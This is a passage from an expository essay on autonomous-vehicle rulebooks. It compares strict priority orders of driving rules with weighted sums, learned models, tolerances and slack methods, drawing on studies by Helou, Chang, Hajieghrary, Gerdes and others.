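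The weakness comes from fitting the weights, because a weighted sum can guarantee the priority order if someone chooses the weights to do so. Chang and colleagues use such a sum to measure how badly driving software fails. Each broken rule adds 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. In a strict order of 14 rules, the highest adds 8,192 and all the others together add 8,191, so breaking the highest rule always adds more than breaking all the others. However, the sum counts only whether the car broke a rule, not how badly.

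A small tree is easy to check because it has few endpoints, at most 16 with four levels. An engineer can trace each path and see whether it includes a test for pedestrian collisions. The result of a path without that test can't depend on such collisions, so the tree might choose the trajectory that hits someone. A tree that tests for pedestrian collisions first and always rejects the trajectory with the collision has the same guarantee as the rulebook. Checking a forest the same way would require working out how the trees' votes combine, which is far too much to do by hand.

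Logistic regression does better on consistency. Helou and colleagues left out the usual constant term, so swapping the two trajectories always reverses the verdict. The model also scores each trajectory separately, so it can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Trees and forests can produce such cycles, or fail to reverse the verdict after a swap, unless their designers prevent it. The decision tree that settles the rulebook's undecided pairs could introduce a cycle that the rulebook alone would never produce.

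A proof about a network that takes in the whole scene would have to cover every arrangement of roads, vehicles and people the car might meet. Developers can test many of these arrangements, but a network that passes every test could still fail on an arrangement they didn't test.

### Changing one verdict

The theorem of Censi and colleagues covers three operations that preserve every strict preference in a rulebook. These operations only settle cases that the rulebook had left tied or unranked, so they can never correct a strict preference that is wrong. To reverse such a preference, an engineer has to swap two priorities, redefine a score or insert a rule higher up, and any of these can change other verdicts.

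The side effects of reordering rules are easy to trace. Swapping two neighbouring rules in a strict order changes the verdict only for pairs of trajectories that tie on every higher rule and in which each trajectory does better on one of the two rules. An engineer can list and inspect those pairs in a test set. For example, swapping the side rule and the clearance rule would make Q win, but it would also favour driving far into the oncoming lane for a little extra clearance.

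A small tree is easier to repair. The engineer can add a question at the endpoint that gave the wrong verdict, and this affects only the pairs that reach that endpoint. Retraining the tree on new data, however, can change the first question and everything below it.

In logistic regression, each weight affects every pair in which the trajectories differ on that rule. If a regulator objected to Q and wanted the model with weights of 6 and 3 to choose P, the side weight would have to rise above 48. With a side weight of 60, Q's penalty would be 3 and P's would still be 2.4. But the tie point would move from a side score of 0.4 to 0.04, so the model would also reverse its choice for every version of Q with a side score between those values. Choices between pairs in quite different scenarios could also change.

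An engineer cannot correct one verdict by editing a forest's questions, because there are too many of them, and a network has no questions to edit. Developers usually add examples and retrain instead. Retraining can change the verdict on any case, so they then compare the old and new versions on a large set of cases. A good explanation can help them decide where to start. The low reading for the cyclist helped Kenny and colleagues find that the planner was missing inputs, a fault that more training examples alone would not have fixed.

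### Judgement inside the rules

A rulebook's priority order is easy to read, but much of the judgement depends on thresholds and formulas that the order doesn't show. For example, the rule about staying within the drivable area could be scored by the area of the car's outline that lies beyond the edge of the road. Chang and colleagues point out that this area stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so a car just past the edge would get the same score as one in the middle of a field. They therefore added the square of the car's distance from the road to the score.

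They also measured how much such choices matter by changing one definition at a time and re-ranking all of Helou's pairs. Rankings based on the original definitions matched 80.97% of the labels.

| New definition | Verdicts changed | Deciding rule changed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance to vehicles: add up all the shortfalls instead of taking the worst | 6 | 1 | 80.92 |
| Clearance to vehicles: sort them into front, left and right by where the car is pointing | 23 | 251 | 81.63 |
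| Correct side of the road: check only the centre of the car | 69 | 171 | 78.95 |

In the middle row, the original version uses the path the car is about to take to decide whether another vehicle is in front, on the left or on the right, while the alternative uses the direction the car is pointing. The two can disagree at a junction. When a car is about to turn left, a vehicle straight ahead is in front by direction but to the right of the path, so the same narrow gap breaks a different rule in each version.

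This redefinition changed only 23 verdicts but changed the deciding rule in 251 pairs, about 15% of the total. In at least 228 pairs, then, the verdict stayed the same, but anyone relying on the one-line explanation would have been given a different reason for it. The harm is small if most of the changes were from one clearance rule to another, but the paper doesn't list them.

Accuracy can't show which account is better, because it changed by less than a point and the people who judged the videos chose a trajectory without giving a reason. Helou and colleagues recommend that annotators of future datasets comment on each choice to improve the quality of the answers. These comments would also let researchers check a rulebook's reasons against people's own.

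### Whether people can read formal rules

Many researchers write driving rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time. A clearance rule might require the distance to every vehicle ahead to be greater than a threshold D at every moment. Chang and colleagues write most of their 19 rules in this logic. It removes the ambiguity of ordinary language, and many researchers say it also makes a specification easy for people to understand.

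*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder and colleagues) builds a planner on such formulas, but notes that two user studies call this into question. The earlier study, *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), asked 62 people to check rules for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each person saw a starting position and a formula that limited how the blue team could move, then decided whether every plan that obeyed the formula would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it.

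People answered 45% of the questions correctly, compared with about 33% expected from random guessing among the three answers. Some questions showed the formula in symbols, some in English text and some as a decision tree. People preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 most experienced were highly confident both when they were right and when they were wrong.

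People tended to approve the formulas, so they did well on the valid ones but were wrong more often than right on those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues found the same tendency in data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), whose participants all had some training in a related logic. This is worrying for safety because a regulator with the same tendency would tend to approve a driving rule that permits something dangerous.

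Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether practice with examples would help. They recruited 55 people for a similar game with two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Before answering, two groups had to draw trajectories that obeyed the formula, one with software that told them when a trajectory broke it and one without. Overall accuracy was 65%. The groups that drew trajectories scored 66% and 67%, not significantly different from the control group's 62%, although they spent about twice as long on the task. Without feedback, 34% of the trajectories drawn didn't obey the formula.

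Halder and colleagues reply that, in engineering practice, experts write the formulas or algorithms derive them from data. This answers part of the concern, since passengers would not have to read temporal logic. But experts also make mistakes. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates dangerous driving situations from an international standard into such formulas. The researchers used a debugging program to find differences between what a formula meant and what they intended, and found it useful even though they had a background in logic.

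These results apply only partly to rulebooks. The grid games were abstract, many participants were novices, and each person had only one session. The task was also harder than explaining one ranking, because people had to consider every plan that a formula allows. It resembles what a regulator does when checking whether a rule gives a zero score only to acceptable driving. Neither study included a priority order, so the results provide little evidence about whether people can follow one.

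The studies also don't show that learned models are easier to understand, since neither tested one. Siu and colleagues looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people. The literature on rulebooks has the same gap. Chang and colleagues call their grouped rulebook "inherently more interpretable" than learned models without testing that claim on readers, and Halder and colleagues cite Helou's paper for a similar claim, which that paper didn't test either.

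Kenny's online study and *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025) both examined how well people understand learned driving. The latter found that people understood a car's decisions better when they could ask questions and read the answers than when they only watched it drive. No published study seems to have compared how well people understand a rulebook and a learned model, so "most interpretable" is the judgement of Helou and colleagues, not a measured result. That judgement is reasonable for the priority order, given how short the explanations and proofs are, but a four-level tree is closer in interpretability than the phrase "by far" suggests.

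Researchers could use Helou's public dataset to test directly how well people can predict each model's choices. They could give one group the rulebook, another the small tree and a third the 14 weights, then show each group new pairs of trajectories and count the correct predictions. Running the test once with the violation scores and once with only the videos would separate the difficulty of reading the model from that of reading the rules.

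## Why a strict order cannot weigh degrees of violation

One pair of simulated drives in the data of Helou and colleagues closely resembles P and Q. In one drive, the car stayed on its own side of the road and passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. In the other, it kept further away by driving slightly on the wrong side. The experts had ranked the correct-side rule above the clearance rule, so their rulebook ranked the close pass higher. All 14 annotators chose the other drive. (The paper's discussion labels this pair C, but the caption lists it as F and gives C to a pair about pedestrians beside the road.)

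Helou and colleagues present the pair as evidence of a possible limitation of strict priorities, but they don't count how many of the rulebook's errors come from that limitation. The rulebook misjudged about 330 of the 1,564 pairs it could rank, and some of those errors came from badly chosen thresholds or missing rules. Logistic regression can trade one violation against another, yet it beat the rulebook and its decision tree by less than a percentage point overall. On the 763 pairs where people agreed most, its lead was about 27 pairs. This is weak evidence that strictness explains a modest share of the errors, because logistic regression also makes mistakes that the rulebook avoids.

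The experts may have put the two rules in the wrong order, so a single pair can't show that strictness is the problem. With clearance on top, the rulebook would have matched the judgment of all 14 people. We need a second comparison to rule out both orders. Suppose trajectory R stays on its own side and passes slightly too close to the other vehicle, while S drives far into the oncoming lane to leave enough clearance. The scores in brackets are for the correct side first and clearance second.

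| Comparison | Choice with correct side on top | Choice with clearance on top | Likely human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (0, 0.8) or Q (0.05, 0) | P | Q | Q |
| R (0, 0.05) or S (0.8, 0) | R | S | R |

Each strict order gets one row wrong, while a weighted sum with suitable weights gets both right. Helou and colleagues don't report a pair like R and S, so the human choice in the second row is a guess, though surely a correct one.

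### What happens as the breach shrinks

With the correct-side rule on top, P beats Q when Q's side score is 0.05. P still wins if that score shrinks to 0.001 or one millionth. If it is exactly zero, the two trajectories tie on the side rule, so the clearance rule determines the ranking and Q wins easily. The ranking is therefore the same for any breach by Q, however small.

The order cannot trade one rule off against the other. If one behaviour violates the side rule by 0.001 less than another, the order ranks it higher, no matter how much clearance it loses.

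The jump at zero also makes the ranking sensitive to measurement error. The side score comes from the area of the car's outline beyond the centre line, so an error of two centimetres in the car's estimated position can turn a zero into a small positive number. For a car driving along the line, that error could decide whether Q ranks above or below P.

A strict order still takes severity into account, but only within a single rule. If two trajectories both cross the centre line, with side scores of 0.05 and 0.4, the strict order prefers the one with 0.05.

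Even when violations are scored by degree, a strict order can let a tiny difference on a higher rule outweigh a large one on a lower rule. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* gives the example of two trajectories with violation scores of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), with the higher rule listed first. The first trajectory ranks ahead because its score on the higher rule is 0.001 lower, despite its much higher score on the lower rule. In the paper, Halder and colleagues call such comparisons overly sensitive.

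In a strict order, lower-ranked breaches cannot outweigh a higher-ranked one, however many or severe they are. Helou's experts placed six rules below the one on keeping to the correct side of the road. A trajectory that broke all six as badly as the scores allow would still be judged better than one whose only fault was crossing the centre line by a centimetre.

### Why no single score reproduces the order

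Much planning software searches for the trajectory with the lowest total score, so engineers would like to convert a strict order into one number. A weighted sum can't do this for every pair of trajectories. If the side rule has a million times the weight of the clearance rule, P still ranks above Q when Q's side score is 0.001, as the order requires. But if Q's side score is below 0.0000008, its weighted total is less than P's 0.8, and Q wrongly ranks above P. A larger weight lowers this threshold, but never to zero.

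No other formula can do it either, as long as both scores vary continuously. The standard proof, usually credited to the economist Gérard Debreu, starts by assuming that such a formula, h(s, c), exists. Here s is the side score, c is the clearance score, and a lower result means a better trajectory.

1. Take any side score s, and compare a trajectory that scores (s, 0) with one that scores (s, 1). They tie on the side rule and the first does better on clearance, so h(s, 0) is less than h(s, 1). These two results mark the ends of an interval on the number line.
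2. Now take a larger side score t. A trajectory that scores (s, 1) beats one that scores (t, 0), because the side rule decides. So h(s, 1) is less than h(t, 0), and the whole interval for s lies below the whole interval for t.
3. Every side score between 0 and 1 therefore has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap.
4. Every interval on the number line contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Pick one fraction from each interval. Because the intervals don't overlap, different side scores get different fractions.
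5. We can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list, for example by the size of their numerators and denominators. That would give every side score between 0 and 1 a place in a numbered list too.
6. But no numbered list contains every number between 0 and 1. For any such list, we can write a decimal that differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second number in its second digit, and so on (using only the digits 1 to 8, to avoid two ways of writing the same number). That decimal is missing from the list. The formula h therefore can't exist.

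The proof fails if the side score can take only finitely many values, because finitely many intervals can fit on the number line. For example, if both scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, they can be combined by multiplying the number of tenths on the side rule by 11 and adding the number of tenths on the clearance rule. P, with eight tenths on clearance and none on the side rule, gets 8. A trajectory with one tenth on the side rule and perfect clearance, which scores 0, gets 11. The clearance part never exceeds 10, so a single step on the side rule always outweighs it, as the tens digit outweighs the units digit in a two-digit number.

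Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of rules, each with finitely many values. Their formula gives each rule its own block of binary digits, with the most important rule's block on the left. Chang and colleagues' sum of powers of two is a special case in which each rule has only two values, obeyed and broken.

Computers store every score with a limited number of digits, so software can in principle always combine the scores into a single number that preserves the strict order. Two 64-bit scores would need a 128-bit number. But such a number is a poor guide for a search that makes small adjustments, because the smallest step on the side rule outweighs any change in clearance. A useful version needs far coarser steps, which somebody has to choose.

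### Weights that work for one planning problem

The proof concerns a score that ranks every possible pair of trajectories correctly. A planner needs only the best trajectory in its current situation, where physics limits how much a small violation of one rule can reduce the violation of another. If the car can take any path between P and Q, for example, each 0.01 of violation on the side rule might reduce the clearance violation by 0.16. Crossing the line then always worsens the weighted sum if the side rule has more than 16 times the weight of the clearance rule, so the weighted sum selects P, as the strict order does. In a tighter space where 0.001 on the side rule removed the full 0.8 of clearance violation, the ratio would have to exceed 800. Finite weights can therefore work in any one of these situations, but the weights required depend on the situation.

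In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck, worked out which weights reproduce the order in a class of planning problems. Their planner uses model predictive control, which plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. It sorts the rules into three ranked tiers for safety, law and comfort.

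To follow the strict order exactly, the planner first minimises safety violations. It then minimises legal violations among the trajectories that are equally good on safety, and does the same for comfort. Finally, it picks the remaining trajectory with the best performance, which includes keeping to the desired speed. This takes four optimisations at every step, whereas a weighted sum of the three tiers and the performance term takes one.

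The theory covers convex problems. Roughly, a problem is convex if any blend of two permitted trajectories is also permitted and scores no worse than the same blend of their scores. Choosing which side of a parked van to pass is not convex, because the average of the two paths goes through the van. The planner therefore approximates the problem near its latest plan with a convex one. The results apply to each of these approximations, not to the choice of side.

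In one of their examples, the planner chooses two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 10, and its performance is 2x + y. The higher rule requires x + y to be at most 8, and the lower rule requires x to be at most 3. The strict order gives x = 3 and y = 5, which obeys both rules and has a performance of 11.

Now suppose that the planner instead pays a penalty of w₁ for each unit by which it breaks the higher rule and w₂ for each unit on the lower rule. There are two ways to gain performance by breaking only one rule:

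- Raising y by 1 gains 1 and costs w₁.
- Raising x by 1 and lowering y by 1 also gains 1 and costs w₂.

If both weights are above 1, breaking either rule, or both together, leaves the planner worse off. Weights of 2 and 2 therefore reproduce the order as well as 200 and 2 do. The higher rule needs no extra weight here because the planner can obey it without breaking the lower one. Each weight only has to exceed the gain from breaking its rule. When two rules conflict, as P and Q do, the gain from breaking the higher rule includes the improvement on the lower one, so the weights may have to be far apart.

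### Linear and squared penalties

The example uses a linear penalty, which rises in proportion to the breach. Engineers often prefer to square the breach before weighting it, because the squared penalty changes smoothly at the point where the car starts to break the rule. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove that squaring can prevent the weighted sum from ever matching the priority order exactly.

Suppose the planner gains 2 points for every unit it scores on the side rule by crossing the centre line, up to one unit. The table shows which side-rule score gives the best total under each penalty.

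| Weight on the side rule | Side score with a linear penalty | Side score with a squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the maximum) | 1 (the maximum) |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 |

With the linear penalty, the first centimetre over the line is penalised as much as any other, so a weight above 2 keeps the car on its own side. With the squared penalty, a very small crossing is barely penalised, so the car always gains more than it loses by crossing a little. At a weight of 100, for example, a side score of 0.001 adds a penalty of only 0.0001 and gains 0.002. Raising the weight tenfold cuts the breach to a tenth, but no weight cuts it to zero.

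The result applies wherever the planner would gain by breaking a rule that the strict order keeps. An earlier planner from the same research group, described in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, has this limitation because it uses squared penalties. The limitation is harmless for many purposes, since few people would object to a side score of 0.001, but it matters to someone who wants the software to guarantee that the car obeys a rule whenever it can.

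### Weights in simulated traffic

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested their theory in nuPlan, a simulator built on recordings of real driving. All their results come from simulation with a research prototype, and they make no claims about Torc's production trucks.

They took one planning problem from each of 14 classes of scenario, such as changing lane or starting a left turn. For each, they tried to calculate the full range of linear weights that would reproduce the strict order, then picked the weights furthest from the edges of that range. This worked in 11 classes. The calculated weights looked quite different from a common rule of thumb, which gives each tier ten times the weight of the next (100:10:1).

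| Ratio of safety, legal and comfort weights | Classes |
|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | 3 |
| About 2:1:1 | 6 |
| 168:1:1 (following a slow vehicle) | 1 |
| 1,503:1:1 (changing lane) | 1 |

The nine nearly equal results support only limited conclusions, because each ratio describes the middle of a range and other weights may also have worked. In the three classes with equal weights, the range was so wide that its middle was the middle of the values the search allowed, from 1 to 100 million, so the ratio there reflects the limits of the search more than the weights the planner required.

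A separate, more informative check of the team's existing weights (1,000, 100 and 10) showed that the comfort weight had to be at least about 89 in two classes, but the rule of thumb set it at only 10. Multiplying all three weights by ten would have met that minimum without changing their ratio. As in the example with x and y, a weight's size relative to the performance cost can matter more than its size relative to the other weights.

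Valid weights also didn't last. The researchers sampled each class every 2.5 seconds, and no class had a single set of weights that worked at every sampled moment. The median set lasted one sampling interval. Weights taken from one moment worked at another moment in the same class in 85 of 219 cases, or 39%.

In one recording of a car following a slow vehicle, the weights were checked every tenth of a second, which is how often the planner makes a new plan. The median set of weights was no longer valid at the next step, and the longest-lasting set stayed valid for 0.3 seconds.

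Weights usually stopped working when different rules began to restrict the car. For example, as the car approaches a parked vehicle, the clearance rule starts to restrict its path, and the gain from breaking the other rules changes. In the 12 classes where the restricting rules were different at every sampled moment, weights taken from one moment worked at another at most 40% of the time. They worked at other moments far more often in the two classes where the same rules restricted the car throughout.

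Lapsed weights don't necessarily make the car drive badly, since the weighted sum may still pick a trajectory close to the right one. In full simulations, 46% of the legal violations produced with the calculated weights corresponded to one under the exact method, compared with 23% for the rule of thumb. But ranking the resulting drives by the strict order showed no clear improvement. The calculated weights beat the rule of thumb in five classes, tied in two and lost in four.

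Hajieghrary and colleagues also tested a planner that normally used the calculated weights and switched to the exact method when the pattern of broken rules changed. The switch caught only 55% of the lapses in a separate check, but this planner's drives still ranked higher than those of the exact method in nine of the 11 classes. They treat the result as exploratory and suggest that the choice that best follows the order now may lead to worse violations a few seconds later. If so, even someone who fully accepts the strict order shouldn't insist that the planner obey it at every instant.

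The main advantage of weights is speed. The weighted sum took a median of 1.14 seconds per step, compared with 10.85 seconds for the exact method. Both prototypes were far too slow for a real car, which would need each step to finish within 0.1 seconds.

### The case for refusing to trade

Many people would call the lack of an exchange rate between rules an advantage, because it blocks excuses for harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that society shouldn't accept self-driving cars as safe if they halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. With invented figures, total deaths might fall from 100 to 50 while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 40. A weighted sum of deaths would count this as an improvement. The example supports a firm limit on harm to pedestrians, but it doesn't quite support ranking every rule, because the limit applies to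 a whole fleet and a rulebook ranks individual trajectories.

In the same paper's second example, which is closer to everyday driving, a car rolls through stop signs whenever it determines that the intersection is clear. Each breach is slight and saves a little time, so a model that trades violations against time saved may well rate the behaviour as acceptable. But if the trade is worthwhile at one empty intersection, it is worthwhile at every similar one, and every car with the same software will make it. The manufacturer has then automated an offence that a human driver would commit once. The paper predicts that people will see this as an unreasonable risk even if the cars are safer overall.

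J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, has developed the legal side of this argument with colleagues at Ford. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, rank three rules:

1. Maintain the duty of care to all road users.
2. Actively avoid harm.
3. Follow the traffic code.

Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview with Gerdes, shows how a priority order works when a bicycle suddenly enters the car's lane. If nothing is coming the other way, the car may cross a double yellow line, because avoiding the collision outranks the traffic code. If another car is coming, swerving would breach the duty of care by endangering a driver who has done nothing wrong, so the automated car stays in its lane and does everything it physically can to avoid the cyclist. It does not estimate whose injuries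 would be worse. Gerdes thinks such estimates are morally dubious and practically impossible, because nobody can predict the outcome of a particular impact.

On this view, avoiding a collision is the only reason for a self-driving car to break a traffic rule. Gerdes rejects the idea that cars should speed because human drivers do, and avoiding a puddle wouldn't justify crossing the centre line either. In *Exceptional Driving Principles*, D'Amato and colleagues argue against treating the traffic code as one consideration to balance against others, because the wider legal system already provides the exceptions that matter. For instance, US appeals courts have accepted, under the defence of necessity, that a driver may speed to prevent injury or death. Obeying the code also gives legislators more control, because changing the code then directly changes how the cars drive.

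Not all engineers treat traffic law this way. A Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, assigns weights to following the planned path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic laws, and uses virtue ethics to help choose them. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier chapter by Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, notes that people accept and sometimes expect rule-bending from human drivers. Gerdes and Thornton found the idea of programming a car to bend rules systematically "somewhat unsettling", but pointed out that Google's cars could already exceed the speed limit on command.

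### What the legal argument means for P and Q

Gerdes's principle doesn't clearly settle the choice between P and Q. P passes very close to the other vehicle but doesn't hit it. If that means crossing the centre line isn't necessary to avoid a collision, the car should choose P, against the view of all 14 people who judged the similar pair.

But D'Amato and colleagues also turn the duty of care into minimum safety margins around the car. If P's gap is smaller than the minimum, P breaks the highest rule. As long as the oncoming lane is empty, Q breaks only the traffic code, so it wins. The strict order then gives the popular answer without any trade-off, because a serious loss of clearance counts as a lack of care and no longer as a minor rule below the centre line. (If the car could slow down and drop behind the other vehicle, it might satisfy both rules.)

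Helou's experts could have split the clearance rule in two and ranked the more serious part above the correct-side rule. This would fix the pair, but a gap one centimetre below the minimum would still justify crossing the line as fully as a gap of almost nothing.

The law handles degree with flexible wording. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for US state laws, requires drivers to stay in their lane "as nearly as practicable" and to keep a distance that is "reasonable and prudent". A court can decide that a slight drift out of the lane was sensible when the neighbouring vehicle was too close. D'Amato and colleagues accept that turning such phrases into engineering requirements takes human judgement. So the law ranks some broad duties strictly but leaves much room for weighing within them.

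The simulations by Hajieghrary and colleagues give some idea of how much violations of lower-priority rules can increase under a strict order. They compared the exact strict order with an older planner that put all the rules in one tier. The older planner's car overlapped with another vehicle in seven of the 16 scenarios. The strict order eliminated the overlap in six of these and greatly reduced it in the seventh, though it introduced a small overlap in one other scenario. The median increase in comfort violations was almost 600%. Most people would accept a much rougher ride to avoid a collision but would be less willing to accept one for a trivial improvement on a legal rule, and a strict order treats both cases the same way.

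Defenders of a strict order describe cars that harm people or break clear laws to save time, and most of us would want a car to refuse that trade. The wrong-side pair is different because both rules exist to prevent collisions and one of the breaches is slight. The car accepts more danger from one vehicle to avoid a brief intrusion into the other lane, so it is hard to see what excuse for harm the rulebook blocks there.

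### A top rule that never ties

A strict order uses a lower rule only to break ties on the rules above it. If the top rule compares trajectories by their probability of collision, two trajectories will hardly ever tie, so the lower rules will almost never affect the result.

Suppose the car's software estimates a collision risk of 1.01 in a million if the car drives on normally, and 1.00 in a million if it brakes harshly and stops at a green light. Under the strict order, the car must stop, even though stopping would prevent only one collision in every 100 million such decisions. The error in the estimates is probably far larger than the difference between them, so the choice would depend mostly on noise.

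Goodall (2014) similarly argued in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that a car programmed to follow a first rule against any harm to people literally might never shift into gear. In their chapter in *Autonomes Fahren* (Maurer, Gerdes and colleagues, 2015), Gerdes and Thornton also saw difficulties with the exact wording of such a rule, which the novelist Isaac Asimov had proposed for robots. They still thought it justified to put the protection of human life at the top.

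How often the top rule overrides the others depends on how it is scored. Helou's collision rules recorded whether the car hit something. About 86% of the pairs contained no collision, so both trajectories scored zero on those rules and the comparison moved to lower-priority rules. Ties at zero were common there too, because the average drive broke only four of the 14 rules.

Helou and colleagues scored finished simulations, where the software could check whether a collision had happened. A car planning its next few seconds can only estimate whether one will happen. The same priority order can therefore work well for judging past drives but be useless for planning, unless someone decides how small a risk must be to count as zero.

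## Models that combine priorities with trade-offs

A designer can keep a priority order but make it less sensitive to tiny breaches by ignoring small violations, ignoring small differences, or sorting the scores into coarse bins. The designer can also give several rules the same rank, or place fixed rules around a score that allows trade-offs. Each method allows trade-offs between rules in some cases and forbids them in others, and most of the difficulties arise at the boundary between those cases.

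### Ignoring small violations

Suppose the rulebook for P and Q treats any side score below 0.1 as zero. Q's score of 0.05 then counts as zero, so the two trajectories tie on the correct-side rule and Q wins on clearance. In the other comparison, S drives far into the oncoming lane to gain a little clearance over R. S's side score of 0.8 is well above the 0.1 tolerance, so R still wins. People would probably make the same two choices, and no strict order of the original rules gives both choices.

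The ranking also cannot contain a cycle, because the tolerance changes each trajectory's score before any comparison, and the strict order then applies to the changed scores as usual.

Many rules already contain a tolerance. A clearance rule gives a score of zero whenever the gap exceeds its threshold, even if a larger gap would be safer. Chang and colleagues score lane centring by the car's total deviation from the centre line, but note that a designer could instead set a deviation below which the car counts as obeying the rule. Wongpiromsarn's risk thresholds similarly allow a chance of collision up to a set limit.

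But the tolerance only moves the jump in the ranking. Q beats P with a side score of 0.099 and loses with 0.101. Crossing the line doesn't affect the ranking when the score is below 0.1, but above 0.1 no gain in clearance from the other vehicle can make up for it.

A planner will also use whatever the tolerance makes free. If crossing the line by 0.09 makes the ride slightly smoother, the car will cross. The designer can prevent this by listing the side rule twice:

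1. Correct side of the road, ignoring scores below 0.1
2. Clearance
3. Correct side of the road, with no tolerance
4. Comfort

Q still beats P, because they tie on the first rule and Q has more clearance. The car no longer crosses the line for comfort alone, because the third rule settles that comparison before comfort is considered. But it will still cross by 0.09 to reduce its clearance score by 0.001, so the order is as rigid as before within the tolerance.

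This design guarantees that a trajectory with a side score of 0.1 or more never beats one below 0.1, provided they tie on any higher rules. To check this guarantee, a reader has to know what 0.1 means on the road, but a brief crossing by half the car and a long one by a tyre's width can both score 0.1.

### Ignoring small differences

A designer might prefer to ignore small differences between trajectories. The side rule then decides a comparison only if the side scores differ by at least 0.1, and otherwise clearance decides. This seems to suit cases where both trajectories break the side rule, such as scores of 0.45 and 0.46.

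Consider three trajectories that cross the line by increasing amounts and leave increasing clearance.

| Trajectory | Side score | Clearance score |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.9 |
| y | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| z | 0.16 | 0.1 |

Trajectories x and y differ by only 0.08 on the side rule, so the method compares clearance instead and prefers y. Trajectories y and z also differ by 0.08, so it prefers z to y, again on clearance. But x and z differ by 0.16, which is large enough to count, so it prefers x to z, and the three preferences form a cycle.

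None of the three trajectories is best, because each loses to one of the others. Software that compares trajectories one pair at a time and keeps the winner would still return one, but which one would depend on the order of the comparisons. It would return z if it compared x and y first, x if it compared y and z first, and y if it compared x and z first.

The same fault could make a car drift into the oncoming lane. Suppose the planner compares each new plan with its current one and accepts a 0.08 increase in the side score in return for more clearance. After ten such steps the score has risen by 0.8, although no single increase was large enough to count. A fixed limit on the side score would stop the drift, but that limit would again be a tolerance measured from zero.

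### Slack measured from the best option

A planner can avoid the cycle by comparing every trajectory with the same reference point. It finds the lowest achievable violation of the top rule and keeps every trajectory whose violation is within a fixed margin, called the slack, of that minimum. It then finds the lowest violation of the next rule among the remaining trajectories, and continues down the list.

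Among x, y and z, x has the lowest side score, 0. With a slack of 0.1 on the side rule, the planner keeps x and y, drops z, and picks y because it has more clearance than x. The planner always reaches an answer, and the order in which it examines the trajectories doesn't affect that answer.

However, the planner's choice now depends on which trajectories are available. Suppose a pedestrian blocks the path that x would take. The lowest side score is now y's 0.08, which brings z within the slack. Of the two, z has the better clearance, so the planner chooses it. Removing x has changed the choice from y to z, even though the planner would not have chosen x.

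This is tolerable for a planner, which has to choose from the options it has, but it is a problem for a judge of finished drives, because the result depends on how thoroughly the judge looks for alternatives. A car that drove z would pass if the judge compared it only with y, but fail if the judge also found x.

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, applied slack to sequential decisions under uncertainty. They thought a strict order was too rigid because it forbids accepting even a minimal risk in exchange for a large saving in cost. In their main example, software chooses a route for a car that can drive itself on some roads but needs a human driver on the rest.

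The priorities in this example depend on whether the driver is tired. If so, the software gives top priority to roads where the car can drive itself, with no slack. If not, travel time comes first, perhaps with some slack so that the route can include more of those roads. The designer can therefore write an exception into the order, as long as the car can tell whether the driver is tired.

Slack can also select compromises that no weighted sum would choose, as Wray and colleagues show. An invented example with three options illustrates this.

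| Option | Cost on the first objective | Cost on the second objective |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

With a slack of 1 on the first objective, the software chooses B. If it instead minimised w times the first cost plus the second, B would beat A only if w were below 4, and beat C only if w were above 6, so no weight would select B. Whether this favours slack is debatable, because C eliminates the second cost for one more unit of the first than B does, and slack rules C out however large that gain is.

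In a sequence of decisions, the planner also has to divide the slack among them. Wray and colleagues limit how much each decision may lose. Their model discounts the future, so a loss t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its size, where γ is below 1. If the total slack is δ, each decision may lose at most (1 − γ)δ, which is 0.1 when γ = 0.9 and δ = 1. Even if every decision loses the full 0.1, the discounted total is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1, so the overall limit holds from every starting point.

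The method is safe but can leave much of the slack unused. Suppose one turn early in the journey would lose 0.5 on the first objective and save a great deal on the second. The total slack of 1 allows it, but the local allowance of 0.1 does not, so the car misses the saving. Because the saving can be any size, there is no limit to how much worse the result can be. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) repeats this criticism, which Wray and Zilberstein had published with Luis Pineda in 2015.

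Miura and colleagues measure the slack once, over the whole journey. Their software finds the lowest expected cost on the first objective and adds the slack to get a limit. It then minimises the second cost within that limit, and so on down the list. Unlike a limit that a designer fixes in advance, this one never rules out every option, because the best choice on the first objective always satisfies it.

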